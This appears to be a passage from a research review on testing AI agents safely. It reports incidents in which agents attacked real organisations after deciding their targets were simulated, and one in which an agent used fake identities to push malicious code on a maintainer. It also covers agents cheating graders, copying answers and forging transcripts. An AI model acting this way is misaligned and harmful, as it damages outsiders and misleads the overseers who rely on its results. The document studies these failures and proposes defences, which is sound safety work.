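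The results for the research model undermine a hopeful conclusion from July, when Anthropic pointed out that its most recent model stopped once it realised that its target was real. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If that chance were the same and independent for each further block of ten actions, the model would stop within 200 actions about 68 per cent of the time. If its decisions were closely related, so that a model that had continued once would keep going, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

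Researchers changed the same model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then ended the task within four turns in every continuation from the point where its target disappeared.

An important weakness of resampling is that the model continues from a transcript in which it has already spent hours trying to break into things, and it may carry on partly because of that history. The rates also depend on how strictly the grader model judges. Anthropic therefore trusts the differences between the edited and original versions more than the rates themselves, because the differences are less sensitive to the grader's strictness.

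### When a real target looks like a good simulation

Anthropic's July report also points out that security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that an agent has left the simulation. Testers make sandboxes realistic so that agents will behave as they would outside, but the more realistic the sandboxes are, the less an agent can infer from realistic details about whether it is in one.

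Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change an agent's mind:

odds that the target is real, after the observation = odds before × P(observation if real) / P(observation if simulated)

Suppose an agent initially puts the chance that its target is real at 1 per cent. It then sees a convincing login page, which every real site of this kind has and 90 per cent of good simulations also have. The chance rises only to about 1.1 per cent. If the agent instead sees something that real systems always show but only one simulation in 1,000 does, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. Mythos 5 had stronger evidence than a login page, because it dealt with a long series of outside email, telephone and payment services, which few exercises would include.

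An agent does not have to be sure that a target is real before it stops. If *p* is the probability that the target is real, *H* the harm that an attack would then cause, and *B* the benefit of completing the exercise, the attack is worth making only if

*pH* < *B*.

If a break-in would cost a real company £100,000 and completing the exercise is worth £100 to the testers, the agent should stop unless *p*, the probability that the target is real, is below 1 in 1,000. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at one point in its run, the model estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent. With the figures in this example, even the lower estimate would be far too high to justify continuing.

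An agent that followed this rule strictly would also refuse many legitimate exercises, because a realistic simulation might never let *p* fall low enough. Testers would then learn how cautious the agent was without learning how capable it was. They can avoid much of the problem by stating which targets the agent may attack, because an agent that attacks only those targets does not need to work out whether anything else is real.

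Training may make the false belief more likely. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes during training that it is in one is usually right. Anthropic thinks this experience may incline models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, but it has not found a definite cause. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website was simulated. Anthropic later trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

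### Repeating the incident in a simulation

To test newer models, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. An automated auditor simulated the surrounding world and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The company counted runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, publishing malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

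The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but not better than every older model. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, scored 22 per cent, and the released version of Opus 4.6 scored 21 per cent. The ranking also depends on the exercise. In simulated coding tasks that could only be completed by probing or breaking the sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

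Anthropic has doubts about how far these results carry over to the real world. The auditor was trying to elicit harmful behaviour, and nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face impossible tasks with unclear permissions. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had also said, correctly, that the environment or the people in it were fake. The results therefore suggest that a model's restraint depends on correctly judging whether people are real, which is worrying after the incidents earlier in the year. They don't show that a model would mistake real people for fake ones, and more runs would not change that.

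### Telling agents what is in scope

Anthropic's original prompts did not state which systems the exercises covered. The company later took Mythos 5's transcript and inserted, near the model's harmful actions, a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of continuations. This fell to 55 per cent when one turn separated the reminder from the continuation, and to 40 per cent when three turns did.

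The original run lasted 1,881 actions, so a single sentence at the beginning might have had little influence by the end. But these continuations started when the model was already pursuing its plan, so the experiment did not test whether a limit stated at the start would have kept it from choosing that plan.

Tests by AISI suggest that stating the scope of an exercise does not reliably keep agents within it. In July, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model AISI had tested sometimes cheated in its security evaluations. By AISI's definition, an agent cheats when it pursues its goal by doing something that the rules forbid or that lies outside the exercise. In September, AISI published a fully simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra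 still occasionally attacked other targets after AISI had explicitly limited the exercise to a list of local systems. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra's stated justification was that the attacks were harmless or not forbidden.

Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Testers can easily fix this by having the automated reply refuse anything outside the list.

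OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within scope ranked the two models in the opposite order to AISI's simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra in none. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent. The two tests used different tasks and counted different things, so both results may be correct. But a company that relied on OpenAI's 0 per cent would have been badly prepared for the situations that AISI created.

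A scope statement should list the permitted systems and specify what the agent may do with any internet connection. It should also explain that the agent may not attack a system just because it can reach it, and how to stop if no permitted route works. The harness can repeat the statement during a long run, since Mythos 5 was much more likely to obey a recent reminder. The network should enforce the same list. If the office assistant may write to only six suppliers, the mail server should reject messages to any other address.

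Testers should also avoid stating unchecked assumptions as fact. Claude was told "You have no internet access", which gave it a reason to explain away evidence that it did. An instruction such as "You should not have internet access; if you find that you do, stop and report it" would give it a reason to stop when it found that evidence.

If testers forbid the office assistant to contact strangers and it obeys, they learn that it follows the rule, but not whether it would leave strangers alone without one. This matters because many companies will not think to write such a rule. Testers can compare the agent's behaviour with and without the rule in a closed simulation, but they should always include the rule when the agent can reach real people.

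### AISI's tests on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI gave agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

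| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts suggest a rate of about 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for Sol, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which left public notes and accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI says Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left behind.

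In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

AISI had allowed the connection, so the agents had not escaped from the sandbox. The task prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents overstepped even when they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended.

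Live access gave AISI evidence that a simulation could not. The agents deceived or tried to deceive real people, and a real maintainer's reaction showed how someone might respond. But AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed. An agent in a simulated network with a real internet connection has reason to be confused, because some of what it sees is invented and some is real.

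The people on the other end had not agreed to take part in a test. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute says it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as newer models became more capable. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run.

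### The same kind of attack in a closed simulation

AISI ran its September test of Astra without an internet connection. It gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts and simulated the outside software projects and their code reviewers. Astra's rate of 29.2 per cent comes from this setup, and the older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack in it. Because nobody could get hurt, AISI could let attacks run to completion and repeat them with different instructions.

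The completion rate depends partly on how the simulated people behave. In the attack that Punto Informatico describes, the simulated reviewer was fooled into approving the malicious code, whereas the real maintainer in July refused it. If AISI had simulated a more suspicious reviewer, fewer attacks would have succeeded, even if Astra had tried just as often. The rate of attempts is therefore a better measure of the model's propensity.

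According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently. Evaluation awareness can make an agent look safer than it is, but here it could make Astra look less safe. In Anthropic's replication, models seemed more willing to cause harm when they concluded that nothing was real.

The danger outside the sandbox then depends on how often an agent makes that mistake about real systems. In the terms of the earlier formula for bias, the agent takes a share *f* of real runs for tests, and does harm at rate *t* in those runs and *r* in the others. Its overall rate in real runs is

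*ft* + (1 − *f*)*r*.

Suppose an agent never attacks anyone it believes to be real, but attacks in 30 per cent of the runs it takes for tests. If it takes half of its real runs for tests, it will attack in 15 per cent of all its real runs. If it takes only 1 per cent of its real runs for tests, it will attack in 0.3 per cent of them.

A closed simulation can help testers estimate *t*, but not *f*, because an agent that decides it is in a simulation there is right. Resampling can provide some evidence about *f* without endangering anyone, since the agent sees material recorded from real systems but cannot act on them. When Anthropic replayed the point in the research model's run where it considered whether the internet was real, the model wrongly decided in 75 per cent of the replays that the internet was simulated. That figure comes from one unusual transcript, so testers would need many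 more to estimate the rate for real work in general.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Whether an agent acts against real people, and how they respond | What the agent believed; how often it would do this in ordinary use | High, unless the network limits where the agent can go |
| Closed simulation | How often an agent attempts an attack under set conditions, and how instructions change this | Whether it would mistake a real target for a simulated one; whether real people would be fooled | None while the boundary holds |
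| Edited transcript from a real incident | How an agent interprets real evidence, and which evidence changes its actions | How often it would get into that situation | None, if the tools are imitated |

Capability tests need the live internet less. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every test with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, so testers did not need open access to find out that these models could break into such a network. If the models had failed, testers would have had to ask whether they lacked a tool that a real attacker could have downloaded.

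According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the closed network had no real users, cloud identity services or people responding to the attack, so the result does not show that the models could evade a competent security team. A misconfigured router had also given the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to run separate tests that start outside and inside the network.

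## Broken tasks and faulty graders

The misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy network made part of the exercise easier than AISI had intended, though it put no outsider at risk. Mistakes like this can make a result misleading even when the sandbox is sealed and realistic. Suppose testers ask the office assistant to pay an invoice but forget to put the invoice in the inbox. The assistant fails, and anyone reading the score may conclude that it cannot pay invoices.

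### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a test of an agent. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded. The missing invoice violates task validity, because an able assistant fails. A grader that accepts the assistant's own report of a payment violates outcome validity.

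| Fault | In the office test | Measured ability | Misconduct it can provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file or tool | The invoice is not in the inbox | Too low | Searching where the assistant has no permission to look |
| No solution | The supplier has closed its bank account | Too low | Riskier and riskier workarounds |
| Answer within reach | A shared folder contains the list of correct payments | Too high | Copying the answer |
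| Grader rejects correct work | It expects "£500.00" and the assistant writes "£500" | Too low | Guessing what the grader wants |
| Grader accepts wrong work | It reads the assistant's report and ignores the ledger | Too high | Reporting work that the assistant never did |

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist, with a third part on how benchmark developers report their results. They applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

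Experts had to do that audit by hand, but Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to check each task's instructions, environment and grading code against a fixed rubric. Across 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks, the agent found major problems in 25.7 per cent of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1 per cent. The rate of major problems was highest in safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 14.1 per cent in coding benchmarks.

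The auditing agent also makes mistakes. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they fully confirmed 73 per cent and at least partly confirmed 91 per cent. If those rates held for the whole collection, between 19 and 23 per cent of tasks would have a major problem, although the checked findings came from only 12 prominent benchmarks. The agent found only 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had fixed independently.

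The high figure for safety benchmarks matters because a broken task can make an agent look safe. An assistant that cannot open the folder with the merger draft cannot leak it. If the folder failed to open in 200 of the 300 runs of the office test, only 100 runs would test whether the assistant leaks the draft, and the upper limit on the leak rate would be about 3 per cent instead of 1.

### Missing files and tasks with no solution

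Testers often leave out something they take for granted from the environment. Wang and colleagues describe a task that tells the agent to examine a project's history with a program that the container lacks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 developer-confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks. Some made the task unsolvable. The environment can also be too small. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which examines Terminal-Bench as software that needs maintenance, discusses tasks in which even the reference solution reaches the memory or disk limit.

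A task can break after release even if no one edits it. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in the original OSWorld no longer worked because the live websites they used had changed. The broken tasks lowered one leading agent's score on the web-browser section by 28 percentage points.

Developers also include impossible tasks on purpose. In the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, some customers ask for things that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. These tasks are reasonable, but the grader counts them as successes whenever the booking database stays unchanged, so it cannot distinguish an agent that refuses because it knows the ticket rules from one that does nothing. As a result, an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent.

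### Answers within reach

Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100 per cent on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them, because it could change the files that contained the tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general case, in which one trick scored 100 per cent on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving anything. All three ran their tests inside a container that the agent could alter, and accepted the results without checking them.

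Two audits looked for such weaknesses on a larger scale. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had three leading models try to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them, and they succeeded on 409 (22 per cent). *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found that more than 90 per cent of tasks were open to cheating in nine of the ten benchmarks it audited. The second figure is probably higher because that audit looked for design flaws that expose nearly every task at once, while the attackers in the first could not see the grader's code. Neither figure measures how often agents cheat without being told to.

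A model may also have seen the answers in training, which isolating the sandbox cannot prevent. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug-fixing problems from public Python projects, and the fixes are public too. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks.

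### Graders that reject correct work or accept wrong work

The same OpenAI audit is the best-documented case of graders that are too strict. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500 in the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

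In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the instructions did not specify. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct repair that used a different name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests required additional work that the description did not mention. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

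Such tests should lower every model's score, but they lower it less for a model that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning release notes that named the option the hidden tests required, so the problem had become a test of memory.

OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, so its audit was poorly suited to finding graders that are too lenient. An earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite found such graders in 26 of the same 500 problems. Other benchmarks have larger errors of this kind. KernelBench tests programs for graphics processors on random data, but always in the same shape and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues calculate that it overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, counted one type of attack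 as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review put the figure at 27.4 per cent, and engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks put it at 34.1 per cent.

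The best model had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If 27.4 per cent are broken, only 72.6 per cent are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that score came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, broken tasks contributed at least 14.4 points. Lenient tests would explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory may explain others.

Faults in opposite directions can cancel in the total and still do damage. Suppose a share *u* of tasks fail every agent, a share *g* pass every agent, and an agent has a true success rate of *a* on the rest. Its score will be

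(1 − *u* − *g*)*a* + *g*.

With *u* at 20 per cent and *g* at 10 per cent, an agent with a true rate of 60 per cent scores 52 per cent, and one with a true rate of 80 per cent scores 66 per cent. The faults reduce the difference between them from 20 points to 14. If the weaker agent finds a way to cheat on a further 20 per cent of the tasks, and the stronger one does not look for it, the weaker one scores 60 per cent, only 6 points behind.

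### ExploitGym's unsolved tasks

Broken tasks sometimes cause more serious problems than wrong scores. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks in the security test behind the July 2026 OpenAI incident might be impossible. OpenAI checked its own results and found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

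This does not quite prove that impossible tasks caused the misconduct. A task that no model has solved may still have a solution, and an agent that can do its task has little reason to ask others for help. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they could reason for longer, and hard tasks take more reasoning. But the link is plausible, because an agent that has tried every permitted route and has a large budget left can only repeat itself, give up or try something forbidden, and these agents rarely gave up.

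Many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the text they had to retrieve, because they were trying to pass a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every ExploitGym task. The agents then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. According to OpenAI, agents had read the published version of the test, whose grader also checks that an agent used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's internal version had no such check.

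Telling the agents exactly how OpenAI would grade them might have ended the attack sooner, but it would also have shown them that a stolen answer was enough to pass. OpenAI would have had to fix the grader before telling them.

### Training in faulty environments

Developers also train agents in sandboxes, where a faulty task or grader can change the agent's behavior as well as its score. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did in the attempts that earned a reward. If a task has no permitted solution, every rewarded attempt must have broken a rule, so training on that task can only reinforce rule-breaking.

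OpenAI's technical report gives several examples of broken tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but the sandbox blocked internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break into the shared package service to reach the files, but failed. Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file that its task required. Its note asking other agents to upload the file was the first message on what became the message board.

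In two other cases, agents received the reward through misconduct. One had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post on a simulated social network with a specified "updated" time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time. A person given the same job would probably have reported that the website lacked the feature.

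Such probing increased during the main model's training, and OpenAI thinks that rewards like these may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in its security tests. Training a second model without the faulty tasks and comparing the two would test this explanation better. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty tasks but finds it hard to catch them all, because its training runs are so large and its infrastructure sometimes fails. A developer that can't rule out faulty tasks has more reason to make sure that models aren't rewarded for breaking out of the sandbox.

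### One model with three time horizons

Testers who catch an agent cheating must still decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

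| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

How testers score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, which puts its time horizon below 16 hours, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, which puts it above. If the testers discard the four cheating attempts, the model has three successes out of six and a horizon of 16 hours.

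Counting cheating as failure estimates how much work the model completes within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing grade by any means, which is a poor guide to its skill at the intended work. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval became 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

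The estimate varies widely depending on how cheating is counted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. All three estimates also depend on METR catching the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success under any rule.

METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test. The rate is still a finding in its own right for a study of propensities, and testers should publish it beside the score.

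### Testing the task before the agent

The most basic remedy is to give every task a reference solution and run that solution in the same sandbox the agent will use, with the same memory, tools and network rules. This would expose the missing invoice, the closed bank account and the website with no way to set a time. Testers need to repeat the check whenever something changes, because tasks that work at release can break later, as some of OSWorld's did.

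The grader needs wrong answers as well as a right one. Zhang and colleagues check existing graders before they trust their verdicts, using some or all of these steps, depending on the benchmark:

1. The grader must accept the reference solution.
2. It must accept some attempts and reject others. The attempts include an empty one and spoiled copies of the reference, for example with one line missing.
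3. If someone removes one of the grader's checks, at least one of these attempts must expose the gap. Otherwise, nobody has tested that check.
4. A person examines every verdict that differs from what the testers expected.
5. Three repeated runs must give the same verdicts.

In the reference run of the office test, the assistant might pay six invoices and file them. In one spoiled run it would pay five and report six, and in another it would do nothing. A grader that passed the do-nothing run would have the same fault as tau-bench. Safety testers should take particular care to include that run, because an assistant that does nothing will pass any test that checks only for leaks.

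A task can be unfair even if its reference solution passes the tests. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes with the original programmer's fix, which passes the tests, but the audit still found serious faults in 82 of the problems. The fix passes because it was written together with the tests. To check a task, someone who has seen neither the fix nor the tests should try to solve it from the instructions alone, and the grader should accept the result if it is correct.

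Zhang and colleagues mainly aimed to have AI write the graders. Their graders' agreement with the official verdicts was 0.79 on a newer version of tau-bench but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. They are useful as a second opinion, but relying on them alone would introduce new faults.

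Testers also need to keep the grader away from the agent. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent calculates the score with standard code, on data that the tested agent never sees. This prevents the tested agent from altering the tests, but it does not help if the tests are faulty.

### Reading transcripts and grading the method

Some faults appear only when agents attempt the task. Zhu and colleagues advise testers to look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only at the hard tasks, those may contain a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, agents succeeded at one kind of attack suspiciously often. The developers traced this to a shortcut in the network, and success rates fell by 10 per cent when they closed it.

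Transcripts then show what went wrong. AI agents can do much of the reading cheaply. Tu and colleagues used them to audit 50 complex biology tasks for less than $15. Wang and colleagues' auditor found more major problems when it could read records of past runs than when it saw only the task files.

Testers are naturally tempted to read only the failed attempts. Any fault they find there has lost the agent a point, so every repair raises the score. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. The rise may be justified, but testers can only know this if they have examined the successful attempts just as closely.

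A grader can also judge how an agent reached its result. OpenAI has announced plans to expand its use of graders that do this in training and that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It has not yet reported results.

A grader that checks how an agent did a task can repeat the mistake of SWE-bench Verified by accepting only one method when several are legitimate. Listing what the agent must not do is safer than prescribing each step. Agents can also fake evidence of their method, as they did when they forged transcripts in July, so the grader needs records that the agent cannot change.

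### A legitimate way to report a broken task

An agent that concludes its task is broken needs an acceptable way to report it. In Anthropic's incidents, one model's quit command did not work, while another model reliably stopped in replays where it had permission to end a failed task. Providing this option takes little effort, and testers should check that it works as carefully as they would any other tool.

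In training, the option also has to pay. Let solving a task earn a reward of 1, let *r* be the reward for correctly reporting that a task is broken, and let *h* be the probability that cheating on a broken task earns the full reward. Reporting then pays better than cheating only if

*r* > *h*.

Ordinary scoring gives no credit for reporting a broken task, so *r* is 0 and cheating has a higher expected score than reporting whenever the grader can be fooled at all. Developers can raise *r*, lower *h* by improving the grader, or penalise cheating that they detect.

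Developers cannot reward every report that a task is broken. If solving a hard task earns a reward of 1 and an agent has a 30 per cent chance of solving it, trying earns 0.3 on average. A guaranteed reward of 0.5 for declaring the task broken would teach the agent to quit. The reward should depend on whether the task really is broken, and the easiest way for developers to know that is to break some tasks themselves.

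### Should some impossible tasks stay?

One objection to repairing or removing every broken task is that real work also includes tasks that can't be completed, because an attachment is missing, an account is closed or a manager asks for two incompatible things. If an agent is tested only on solvable tasks, its employer doesn't know what it will do when it should report that a task can't be done. The July incident suggests that some agents are most dangerous in that situation.

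The objection is right about tests of propensity, but it only supports impossible tasks that testers have planned. An accidentally impossible task counts as a failure in the ability score, and nobody has decided what the agent should have done. When testers plan the task, they can specify the correct response, such as telling the manager which attachment is missing. They can also score the task separately from ability and watch for attempts to get around the problem. They need to run it in a closed sandbox, because they are deliberately creating the conditions in which agents have attacked real systems.

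Testers should pair each impossible task with a solvable version that looks almost the same. In the office test, one version includes the supplier's new bank details in an earlier email, and the other omits them. An assistant that always gives up would get half of these tasks right, and one that never gives up might too. If testers give credit only when an assistant handles both versions correctly, both of these assistants score zero.

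The test can have a different proportion of impossible tasks from real work, as long as the testers adjust for the difference. Suppose the assistant breaks a rule in 10 per cent of impossible tasks and never otherwise. If 2 per cent of real tasks are impossible, it will break a rule in 0.2 per cent of its real tasks. At 50 tasks a day, that is about once every ten working days.

Tasks such as the 198 in ExploitGym are harder to classify because nobody knows whether they have a solution. If testers removed them all, a test of maximum ability could not distinguish a stronger model from its predecessors. Testers can instead keep these tasks in a separate group, limit how long an agent may spend on each, and give it a way to stop. They should also assume from the start that agents working on these tasks will look for a way out of the sandbox.

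## What practitioners say is missing

Some testers need a sandbox that can contain an agent that tries to escape, give it realistic tools and run the same task thousands of times. In August 2025, UK AISI said it had built its own toolkit because no existing product offered the security, scalability and flexibility its agent tests needed.

These needs conflict in the office test. A service that only runs Python code may be very secure, but it has no mail server through which the assistant could leak the merger draft. Containers can hold the whole simulated office cheaply. Virtual machines provide stronger isolation but cost more, so the same budget covers fewer runs.

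UK AISI's statement is its judgement as a buyer, and the institute did not name the products it rejected or publish a comparison. But the problem persists. METR's hardened sandboxes, for example, still cannot use graphics processors.

### Tests that represent real use

A toolkit isolates the agent, but testers still have to build the environment inside the sandbox. On 30 July 2026, after finding that its models had attacked real organisations, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate powerful agents "both safely and realistically", including how to weigh the realism of a live internet connection against the risks.

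In September, Anthropic said that building alignment evaluations that represent how a model behaves in deployment is "an open research problem". Its testing before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. None of its security exercises had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company is now adding impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs that last thousands of turns.

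This admission is fairly strong evidence, because a company that sells models would rather report that its tests work. But Anthropic also uses it to argue for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, so the admission serves one of the company's aims.

Adding each incident to the test suite still leaves many situations untested. If the office assistant's behaviour depended on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether its manager is in a hurry and whether the task is possible, there would be 1,024 combinations. Running each one 300 times would take 307,200 runs and cost about $22 million at the $72 per task of the most successful setup on *OSWorld 2.0*. Testers therefore have to choose a sample, which may leave out a combination that would cause an incident.

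### Environments made faster than staff can check them

Developers also need environments for training, and they need many more of them than for testing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes some of the faulty training environments to scale and unstable infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the same problem in more detail. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case. If such a system flags 100 environments a month and reviewers can settle only 80, the backlog grows by 20 every month. Reviewers under pressure may start to dismiss flags too easily. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in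 training for longer.

In April, the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated them only after fixing them. In February, it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one.

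To test the effects of faulty training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight other Anthropic models never did. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour. But because all 80 environments were selected for their faults, it doesn't show how much harm such environments do when they make up a tenth of the training mix.

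Anthropic discloses the time and staff its effort required. Besides the month-long freeze, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. That effort covered the whole company, so it can't show how much a sandbox would cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists similar burdens at OpenAI, including computing resources and slower training cycles. A small research group needs many of the same checks but has no product engineers to reassign.

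### Requirements for outside test providers

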